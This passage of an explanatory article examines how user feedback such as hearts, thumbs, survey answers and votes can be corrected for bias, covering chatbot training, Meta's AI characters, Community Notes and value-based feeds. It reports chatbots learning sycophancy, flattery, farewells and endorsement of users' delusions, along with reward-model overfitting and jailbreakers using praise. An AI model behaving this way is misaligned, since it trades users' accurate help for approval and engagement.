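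The 28% increase is small in absolute terms, from about 100 hearts per 100,000 messages before the training to about 128 afterwards, while the average helpfulness score fell by 16%. That score came from a reward model trained on annotators' judgements, so it has its own biases, but the researchers treated the fall as a real drawback. With the smaller weight, the gain in hearts is uncertain, as its 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 19%.

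Most of the change was in tone. The chatbot became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. The reward model was poor at telling factual answers from false ones. It also sometimes gave low scores to appropriate refusals, because people rarely give a heart to a chatbot that won't help them.

*Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* argues that making a model warmer may also make it less accurate. The researchers asked original and warmer models the same questions, with and without a user's mistaken belief, such as "I think the answer is X". They separated sycophancy from ordinary mistakes by counting the correct answers that became wrong when the belief was included.

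These results show that user feedback can train a chatbot to earn more hearts, and in that sense to please its users more. Han and colleagues don't claim that hearts measure satisfaction directly, and they suggest rewarding the chatbot for hearts only when its answer is also helpful. The chatbot might then say goodbye only when the user is leaving.

### Meta's AI characters

Meta later used a wider range of reactions to improve AI characters, which people create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the model behind these characters, eight of which Meta tested after the public launch in July 2024. The researchers aimed for engagement and measured both how regularly people chatted (breadth) and how much they chatted when they did (depth).

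The main reward came from annotators who compared pairs of answers, which the team turned into scores with the Bradley–Terry model. The team also built models to predict five things that users might do after an answer:

- continue the conversation within ten minutes
- add a heart
- give a thumbs up
- give a thumbs down
- write feedback about the answer.

Nie and colleagues found four biases in these signals, one of which concerns timing. If you ask a chatbot to plan a holiday and it asks about your budget, you are unlikely to give the question a thumbs up, even if it leads to a much better plan. You may save the thumbs up for the finished plan. A model trained on this feedback will learn to give long answers rather than ask useful questions.

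People also give a thumbs up at the end of a conversation, when both sides are saying thank you and good night. The reward model then learns to score flattery and farewells highly, much as Meta's other chatbot learned to favor them. The researchers see this as the same sycophancy problem that OpenAI found.

The balance of positive and negative ratings also varies between activities, such as romantic role-play and image generation. If 90% of ratings are positive for one activity and 50% for another, a reward model can predict many ratings correctly just by recognising the activity, without learning what makes one answer better than another. Worse, it might give a high score to an answer that turns an ordinary chat into the higher-rated activity.

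The researchers also found that their reward models relied too much on signs of satisfaction earlier in the conversation and too little on the answer they were supposed to score. If a user has been delighted so far, the next answer will probably score well even if it is mediocre.

The team's most visible failure was version 12, released in November 2024. Before releasing a version, the team had a reward model compare its answers with those of the previous version, and counted how often the new answer won. In the table, "user traffic" means prompts from the public, and "internal traffic" means prompts from Meta's own staff and contractors:

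| Version | Wins on user traffic | Wins on internal traffic | Change in engagement depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 66.5% | 63.7% | +18.2% |
| 12 | 70.7% | 43.7% | −2.9% |
| 13 | 58.8% | 57.3% | +19.4% |
| 14 | 68.1% | 57.3% | +11.2% |

Version 12 had the best score on user traffic but the worst result with real users. Although the reward model had predicted a large improvement, depth fell slightly (confidence interval −5.6% to −0.2%) and breadth hardly changed.

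Nie and colleagues blame overfitting to the reward model. Training had pushed the chatbot towards kinds of answers that the reward model could not judge reliably. They think the gap between the two win rates shows that version 12 had adapted to the particular user conversations the reward model was trained on, rather than improving in general.

The paper doesn't say that version 12 was trained on thumbs or other user reactions. It does cite version 12's failure as one reason for not using those reactions directly in reinforcement learning, so there may have been a connection. But the reward came mainly from annotators' comparisons, and a chatbot can overfit to a reward model built from those too. The failure is therefore better evidence against pursuing any reward model's score too far than against using thumbs in particular.

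The researchers responded by aiming to keep win rates below 65%. They write that later versions did so, but version 14 reached 68.1% on user traffic, and engagement still rose substantially. Version 11 had also exceeded the limit and done well. Version 12 stands out more because its two win rates pointed in opposite directions, although one failure isn't enough to establish a rule.

The team still uses two of the signals, thumbs up and continuing the conversation, but only to help choose training examples. Several candidate models answer a prompt, the team's software scores the answers, and the new model learns to imitate the best ones. In reinforcement learning, the chatbot keeps producing new answers and adjusting to their scores, so it has many more chances to learn that saying "bye" raises its score. Choosing examples can still favour flattering answers, but only ones the candidate models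 have already written.

By Kleinberg and colleagues' reasoning, version 13's 19% gain in depth could mean that people found the characters more valuable or just harder to leave. Meta's week-long tests were probably too short to tell which.

### Learning from what users write

People also react to answers in words. A user who replies "Could you label the y-axis?" tells the chatbot what its chart was missing, which a thumbs down would not. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, used two public collections of conversations to study whether models can learn from such replies. They counted praise as positive feedback. They counted a reply as negative if the user rephrased a request, pointed out a mistake, or asked for something the answer had left out.

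Praise was rare and complaints were common, especially later in a conversation. In one of the collections, WildChat, 85 of the 86 messages that the researchers labelled from the fifth turn onwards contained some kind of feedback. This casts doubt on continued conversation as a sign of approval, because people may be writing again to get a mistake fixed. Conversations also tended to continue when chatbots endorsed users' delusions, according to research by Moore and colleagues cited in *Characterizing the spiral*, an article on delusions associated with AI.

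Even praise was a mixed signal. Prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average, and some praise came from people trying to "jailbreak" a model, or get it to produce content it should refuse. They praised the model when it cooperated so that it would keep cooperating. This praise was strategic even though there was no public score to influence. A developer who rewarded every praised answer would also train the next model to cooperate with jailbreak attempts.

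The researchers therefore focused on answers that users had complained about, and had a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, write new ones. In some cases they gave it only the original request, and in others they also included the first answer and the complaint. For comparison, they had it rewrite answers from randomly chosen conversations. They then trained two small models, Vicuna and Mistral, on 20,000 conversations of each kind.

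The trained models then took two tests. MT-Bench has 80 short questions that people wrote for the purpose, while WildBench uses longer and more complex requests from real users. These are the scores after training on conversations from WildChat, where higher is better:

| Training examples | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
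| Random conversations | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| Complaints, not shown to the rewriter | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| Complaints, shown to the rewriter | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Showing the complaints to the rewriter gave the best results on the short questions but the worst of the three kinds of training on the complex ones. With conversations from the other collection, showing the complaints helped Vicuna but not Mistral on MT-Bench, and both models again scored lower on WildBench than with random conversations. Much of the overall improvement came from imitating a stronger model, which doesn't require user feedback.

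Liu and colleagues suggest that learning from complaints teaches a model to guess what people have left unsaid. That would help with a vague request, but could hurt when the user has given detailed instructions. For example, a model that has learned to add labels to charts might add them even when the user asked for none.

Errors in identifying the feedback may have contributed. The researchers used GPT-4o-mini to classify users' messages as praise, complaint or neither, and on complete conversations it matched the human labels only 55% of the time. Better software might extract more useful feedback from the same messages. The small models also date from 2023, and GPT-4 graded their answers, so the results might differ for a current model judged by people.

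Coding assistants can also record whether programmers accept or reject suggested code. Programmers use the code they accept, but accepting it may not express strong approval. It may take only a single keypress, and the programmer may accept a line only because editing it is quicker than typing a new one. The assistant's developer could wait a day and then check whether the line is still there and whether the program passes its tests. By then the programmer has had time to notice many mistakes, though probably not a security hole.

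## Methods for recovering considered judgements from feedback

Nobody can observe a considered preference directly, so researchers and platforms try to remove particular distortions from the feedback people give. Each method leaves other distortions in place. For example, a separate button for agreement could keep Chloe's opinion of landlords out of the score for Maria's plumbing advice, but it wouldn't bring in votes from people who rarely vote.

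### Changing the question

On the discussion forum LessWrong, readers can cast two votes on a comment. The karma vote affects where the comment appears and counts towards its author's reputation, while the agreement vote expresses agreement or disagreement and affects neither. The forum experimented with its voting system in *Open Thread—Jan 2022 [Vote Experiment!]* (2022) and introduced agreement votes in all new comment threads in June 2022. The Effective Altruism Forum adopted the same system soon afterwards.

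Two votes are more informative than one only if people use them differently. On the Effective Altruism Forum, comments with high karma also tended to have high agreement scores. People may have thought comments were better because they agreed with them, a bias the extra vote should remove. Or true comments may have earned both kinds of vote because they were useful and convincing.

Upvote and agreement totals can also rise together because some comments have more readers, even if nobody confuses quality with agreement. Suppose 30% of each comment's readers upvote it and 30% vote that they agree with it, and the two decisions are unrelated. A comment with 1,000 readers gets 300 of each vote, and one with 100 readers gets 30 of each.

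There is little evidence on whether karma became a better measure of quality. A forum could find out by giving randomly chosen threads one kind of vote and the rest two, then asking independent readers to rate the comments.

Some LessWrong users disliked having to make two decisions about each comment. One couldn't interpret a score of +8 for karma and −9 for agreement without knowing how many people had cast each vote. Others thought agreement should affect the ranking of comments. That makes sense when someone asks which washer fits a tap, since the answer most plumbers agree with should probably be at the top. It makes less sense in a debate, where it would push down good arguments for unpopular views.

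Asking voters to label their reasons is another way to separate motives. On the technology news site Slashdot, moderators who raise or lower a comment's score choose a reason such as "Insightful", "Funny" or "Troll". A reader who wants information can then discount the jokes. But a label only records the reason a voter gives. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people described a chatbot that took their side as "objective". Someone who enjoys being agreed with may likewise sincerely choose "Insightful".

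Hiding scores until people have voted addresses herding, but it may deprive voters of useful information. *Sequential Voting Promotes Collective Discovery in Social Recommendation Systems* (2016) compared sequential with independent voting on explanations for an art course and a computer science course. Sequential voting concentrated upvotes on a few explanations significantly more than independent voting did in the art course, with a similar trend in computer science. The researchers suggest that this herding helped people find good explanations more efficiently. If most explanations are poor and readers have time for only three, following earlier votes may be better than choosing at random.

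A site can also leave scores visible and correct for herding afterwards. *Counterfactual Voting Adjustment for Quality Assessment and Fairer Voting in Online Platforms* (2025) describes a method that gives less weight to votes that follow the majority and more to votes that oppose it. Suppose one answer gets three upvotes and then three downvotes, while another gets alternating upvotes and downvotes, so both have a score of zero. The method rates the first answer slightly lower (−0.146 against −0.118) because its later upvotes may have been imitation, whereas its first downvote went against a clear majority.

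This assumes that the order of the votes reflects social influence. An answer about software could get the same sequence of votes if it was correct until an update made it wrong. In that case, the site should mark the answer as outdated rather than treat the early votes as imitation.

### Asking a random sample

Platforms can also ask people directly what they think of a post. In January 2026, Meta described its User True Interest Survey, which it uses for Facebook Reels, a feed of short videos. Each day Meta randomly selects some viewing sessions and asks users, "To what extent does this video match your interests?" Users answer on a scale from 1 to 5. Because the selection is random, the survey also reaches people who don't feel strongly enough to look for a button. People can still ignore the question, so Meta weights the answers to correct for nonresponse.

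Meta gets thousands of answers a day, far too few to cover every user and video, so it trained a small model to predict the answers. The model estimates the probability that a video matches a user's interests, using the main ranking system's existing predictions and information about the user and the video. The ranking system modestly boosts videos with high estimates and moves those with low estimates down.

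Meta compared the model with the rules it had previously used to infer interests:

| | Earlier rules | Survey model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy: share of all videos classified correctly | 59.5% | 71.5% |
| Precision: share of predicted matches that were real | 48.3% | 63.2% |
| Recall: share of real matches that were found | 45.4% | 66.1% |

When the earlier rules identified a video as a match, users disagreed more than half the time. The three figures imply that about 39% of the videos in the test were real matches, so picking videos at random would have had about that precision, not far below the rules' 48.3%. Calling every video a mismatch would have been right about 61% of the time, slightly more often than the rules were. The survey model is clearly better, but more than a third of its predicted matches are still wrong.

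Meta then tested the model on more than 10 million users. High survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ones fell by 6.84%, and total engagement rose by 5.2%. Meta also reports better retention.

The higher ratings show that the model learned to predict survey answers. They are weaker evidence that people were better off, because the same question supplied both the training data and one of the measures of success. The question also covers only people's interests, which can differ from what they want in their feeds. Dev wants less football in his feed, but if Meta asked whether a football clip matched his interests, he would truthfully answer "a great deal".

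In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) at Meta asked users of a large social media platform in 18 countries how likely they were to return to the platform "to view more posts like this." The survey ran in December 2024 and January 2025. It could appear after any recommended video, including one the user had skipped, so it could also reach people who disliked what they saw.

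The researchers used past behaviour and other information to predict whether each person would return the next day. These predictions were right 78% of the time, and adding the answer to the new question raised this to 83%. Adding answers about whether the video had been worth the person's time, or how well it matched their interests, made no detectable difference. The question about interests used the same wording as the survey on Facebook Reels. These results are consistent with Meta's report that its survey model improved retention, because an answer can help the platform choose videos that bring people back even if it doesn't help predict who will return.

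In a 14-day test, the platform boosted or demoted videos according to how a model expected users to answer the question about returning. Sessions per user rose by 0.03%, with a margin of error of 0.026 percentage points. Users pressed "Not interested" 2.6% less often and reported 1.36% less content.

Both projects thus count retention as a success, although people also return to things they would like to give up. Someone who can't stop watching celebrity gossip may truthfully answer that they are "very likely" to come back. The answer predicts what they will do but is little evidence of whether they want to do it. Bakhshi and colleagues acknowledge that next-day returns and a 14-day test can't establish longer-term value to users.

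Surveys can also find dissatisfaction that ordinary feedback misses. *USM* (2024), a paper by researchers at TikTok, describes surveys in the feed that help the platform limit unpleasant experiences. It notes that negative signals are scarce, so recommendation software tends to give more weight to positive ones. A user upset by a video may just scroll on, leaving the platform no complaint to learn from.

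*Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) treats questionnaire answers as sparse but high-quality evidence of users' "true satisfaction". These answers are probably better evidence than clicks, since people know what they were asked, but the usual objections to stated preferences still apply.

### Correcting for who responds

A common way to correct for nonresponse is inverse propensity weighting, which weights each answer by 1 divided by the probability that the person would respond. If one in twenty people like you responds, your answer counts twenty times, to represent you and the nineteen who didn't respond.

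The earlier podcast example shows how this works. Listeners would have given the podcast an average of 3.4 stars if everyone had rated it, but the ratings it received averaged 3.7 because indifferent listeners rarely responded:

| Rating | Ratings received | Propensity | Weight | Weighted ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 stars | 12 | 40% | 2.5 | 30 |
| 3 stars | 3 | 5% | 20 | 60 |
| 1 star | 5 | 50% | 2 | 10 |

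The weighted ratings match the opinions of the original 100 listeners, and their average is 3.4.

The correction works here because the propensities are exactly right. Suppose the podcast's host thinks that 10% of indifferent listeners respond, but only 5% do. Each 3-star rating then counts ten times instead of twenty, and the average comes out at about 3.6. Chance also matters when a few people represent many others. Even with the right weights, the estimate would be 3.3 if there were four 3-star ratings instead of three. Analysts often limit very large weights to reduce this noise, but doing so restores some of the original bias. Weighting also can't recover the opinion of indifferent listeners if they never respond.

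Real services have to estimate propensities, usually from characteristics such as age, region and past activity. Weighting by these estimates may not help if ratings are missing not at random. For example, if indifferent listeners are equally common at every age, weighting by age leaves the average at 3.7.

Bakhshi and colleagues weighted their answers by demographics and past behaviour, and checked that, with the weights applied, respondents' characteristics closely matched those of the people they had asked. This check is useful, but it doesn't show that the two groups felt the same about the videos. To find out, a platform could contact a random sample of people who ignored the survey and try harder to get an answer, perhaps by paying them.

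### Separating preference from the decision to act

Implicit feedback has an additional problem because inaction is ambiguous. If someone doesn't copy a chatbot's answer, they may have disliked it, or they may have liked it and had no reason to copy it. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, try to separate these cases. Several of them worked for Xiaohongshu, the company behind the RedNote app. Their method, ImplicitRM, starts from a simple equation:

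copy = preference × action.

Preference is 1 if the user likes the answer and 0 if not. Action is 1 if the user is inclined to express a preference by copying and 0 if not. A user copies the answer only if both are 1, so a user who doesn't copy it either didn't like it, wasn't inclined to copy, or both.

Suppose 60% of users like the answers they get, both to factual questions and in casual chat. For factual questions, 90% of users are inclined to copy an answer they like, compared with 30% in chat. If a user doesn't copy an answer, the probabilities are:

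| Explanation | Factual question | Casual chat |
|---|---|---|
| Liked it but was not inclined to copy | 13% | 51% |
| Disliked it and would have copied a better answer | 78% | 15% |
| Disliked it and was not inclined to copy anyway | 9% | 34% |

When a user doesn't copy an answer, that is good evidence of dislike after a factual question but almost no evidence of it in casual chat. ImplicitRM trains a reward model on the probability that the user liked each answer, so an uncopied answer in chat would count as roughly half liked and half disliked. It then re-estimates how often people like answers and how often they act, for example by copying, and repeats the process.

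The researchers prove that this removes the bias if the estimated probabilities are correct. But copying data alone don't determine those probabilities. If users copy 18% of a certain kind of answer, they might like 60% and copy 30% of the ones they like, or they might like 20% and copy 90% of those. Both explanations predict the same number of copies, so choosing between them requires other information or an assumption. A platform could get that information by asking a random sample of users whether they liked the answer.

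The researchers tested ImplicitRM on three sets of answers that already had explicit ratings. They simulated the copying, which let them check the reward model's predictions against the ratings. On one set, HelpSteer, the predictions explained 31% of the variation in whether people liked an answer, compared with 12% for a simple model that treated every uncopied answer as disliked. Ordinary inverse propensity weighting explained only 6%, because it also treated uncopied answers as disliked. On the other two sets, it did no worse than the simple model.

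The simulated users copied only answers they liked, so these results show that the method can work when its assumptions hold. Real people also copy an answer to mock it or to ask a friend whether it is true. The researchers acknowledge that feedback can be noisy and mention accidental clicks. Meta's character team was more cautious, using such signals only to help choose training examples.

Even with perfect estimates of each user's propensity to give feedback, a developer could recover only how all users would have reacted, including those who stayed silent, and not what they would prefer after reflection. Cheng and colleagues asked every participant in their experiments to rate the advice, and people still preferred a chatbot that took their side. Weighting a company's thumbs-up data to represent all its users would preserve that preference, and might even strengthen it if the people who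 enjoy flattery most tend to keep chatting instead of pressing the button.

### Discounting group loyalty

Votes also mislead when one group outnumbers another. Birdwatch, the Twitter programme that became Community Notes, originally published a note if a large enough share of volunteers rated it helpful. Volunteers strongly preferred notes from their own side, so a political majority could decide what appeared. On 28 February 2022, Twitter introduced a "bridging" algorithm that selects notes that people with different views agree are helpful.

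The algorithm predicts each volunteer's rating of each note, where 1 means helpful, 0.5 somewhat helpful and 0 not helpful:

predicted rating = overall mean + rater term + note term + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint).

The rater term accounts for people who are generous or harsh with every note. The viewpoint factors place each rater and each note on a line, and the product of their positions raises the predicted rating if they are on the same side of zero and lowers it if they are on opposite sides. The note term captures what the other terms don't explain, and it determines whether the note can appear. In the version that Bertani and colleagues studied, a note needed a term of at least 0.40.

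The software finds the positions that best explain the ratings, without any labels for who is on the left or right. People who tend to rate the same notes helpful therefore end up close together.

Suppose 90 volunteers have a viewpoint of −1 and 10 have a viewpoint of +1. The overall mean is 0.3, and every rater term is zero. One note identifies an old photograph, while the other accuses a politician of lying:

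| | Photograph | Politician |
|---|---|---|
| Rated helpful by the 90 | 75% | 95% |
| Rated helpful by the 10 | 75% | 15% |
| Rated helpful by all 100 | 75% | 87% |
| Note's viewpoint | 0 | −0.4 |
| Note term | 0.45 | 0.25 |

For the note about the politician, the formula gives 0.3 + 0.25 + 0.4 = 0.95 for the larger group and 0.3 + 0.25 − 0.4 = 0.15 for the smaller one. The old rule required 84% of raters to find a note helpful, so it would have published this note and not the one about the photograph. The bridging algorithm publishes the photograph note and not this one, because the viewpoint part of the formula accounts for most of the larger group's enthusiasm and the group's size no longer helps the note.

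The real calculation also penalises large terms, and penalises rater and note terms more heavily than viewpoint terms. It therefore tends to attribute ratings to shared viewpoints, and credits a note with general helpfulness only when shared viewpoints are not enough to explain its ratings.

Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026), in *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*, compared 8,805 notes and 4,367 contributors from before and after the change. Contributors split less cleanly into two opposing groups afterwards, and a measure of this division fell from 0.740 to 0.649. They also rated each other more harshly, as the share of negative interactions rose from 32% to 39%, but these interactions followed party lines less closely.

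The researchers suggest that volunteers adapted to the new rule, which a banner on the rating page had explained. Results were similar among people who took part in both periods, so new recruits can't fully account for the change. But every contributor switched to the new algorithm at the same time, so there was no comparison group, and other changes on Twitter or in the news could have had the same effect.

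Evidence that the notes improved is weaker. Ten independent evaluators judged 80 notes from each period, and the average score rose from 15.5 to 28.8. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.155), though a real improvement could easily go undetected in a sample this small.

Waiting for agreement also delays notes and keeps many from appearing. Bertani and colleagues cite research finding that only about 13% of posts with at least one note ever display one, and that notes appear an average of 26 hours after the post. Half of a post's reposts happen within about six hours. If the number of reposts still to come kept halving at that rate, about 95% of reposts would happen before a note appeared at 26 hours.

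A single axis of viewpoints may also be too simple. Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, fitted the model to 212.9 million ratings and found a second kind of disagreement, largely independent of left and right. They interpret it as trust in institutions such as health agencies and mainstream news outlets. Adding this second axis reduced prediction error on unseen ratings by 6%, while adding a third barely helped.

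Among notes that had at least 100 ratings and hardly divided left from right, X published 71.5% of those least divisive on the second axis and 11.7% of those most divisive on it. A left-wing and a right-wing volunteer who both trust health agencies may agree on a vaccine note, but that isn't enough to get it published if volunteers who distrust those agencies reject it.

This doesn't mean X should publish more of these notes. Andreou and Sirivianos point out that a model with two axes wouldn't publish the notes under the current rule either, because their note terms are low in both models. X could require agreement across both divisions, which would be stricter, or across either one, which would be more lenient, but the data don't show which is better.

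Raters also agree more easily on some subjects. X published 27.2% of notes about scams but only 6.7% of those about immigration. Hardly anyone defends a fake cryptocurrency giveaway, but an accurate correction about immigration may help one party, and the other party's supporters can keep it hidden by rating it unhelpful. The algorithm counts disagreement between camps against a note even when one camp is right. It also can't correct a mistake that both camps make.

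Some languages have too few raters. X published 7.76% of notes in Greek, compared with 10.85% of all notes. When Andreou and Sirivianos adjusted for the number of ratings per note, the Greek figure rose to 11.68%. The low Greek rate therefore seems to reflect a shortage of volunteer raters more than unusual disagreement. Of the ten language communities examined, only Hindi remained below the overall rate after the adjustment.

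The algorithm may be open to manipulation too. Andreou and Sirivianos cite simulations by Truong and colleagues in which small coordinated groups influenced which notes appeared. They also cite an argument by Alimohammadi and colleagues that the search for consensus pressures volunteers with minority views to rate as the majority does. Volunteers who give in make the notes look less divisive without having changed their minds.

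### Letting people choose values

A platform can let people set general priorities instead of inferring what they want from their reactions. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues built a feed that people could reorder by choosing among the 19 values that Epstein and colleagues had studied. Each value had a slider from −1 (show me less) to 1 (show me more). A language model, GPT-4o, scored how strongly each post supported each value, from 0 to 6. The software multiplied each score by the user's slider setting for that value and added the results.

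Suppose someone gives caring a weight of 1, achievement 0.5 and power −1. A post about a nurse who won an award scores 4 for caring, 2 for achievement and 0 for power, which gives 4 + 1 − 0 = 5. A chief executive's post about crushing a rival scores 0 for caring, 6 for achievement and 5 for power, which gives 0 + 3 − 5 = −2. The post about the nurse appears first, however many likes the chief executive's post gets.

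This removes the need to guess someone's values from what they click, but it depends on the software recognising those values in posts. The researchers found that GPT-4o's scores differed from the average of several people's scores for the same posts by 0.95 points on average, slightly less than an individual human rater's did (1.07).

They then tested whether users could recognise the result. Each of 141 people saw two versions of their own X feed side by side, one using X's ranking and the other favouring a value they had rated highly in a questionnaire. People correctly identified the second feed 76.1% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. They did much better with some values than others, identifying the feed 89.7% of the time for caring but only 47.1% for interpersonal conformity, which means avoiding upsetting or harming people.

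In another experiment, 250 people used the sliders themselves. Those who changed several sliders recognised their feed less often (61.5% of the time) than those who changed only one (72.6%). This may be because some users gave conflicting instructions, such as asking for both more tradition and more independent thought.

Someone could correctly identify the feed with more posts about caring and still find it dull after a week, so recognising a feed doesn't show that they are glad to have it. In a longer trial, researchers could let people keep either feed and ask them every few weeks whether they still wanted it. The software was also limited to reordering posts that X had already selected for the "For You" feed, so it couldn't bring back anything X had left out.

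The scoring also doesn't distinguish posts that attack a value from posts unrelated to it, since both get a 0 for that value. Someone who sets tolerance to 1 will see more posts that support tolerance, but the tolerance score won't rank an intolerant rant below a holiday photo.

The 19 sliders wouldn't help Dev much, because none of them is about football or plumbing. The researchers suggest letting people describe what they want in ordinary language. With that, he could ask for "more repairs and less football, except on Saturdays".
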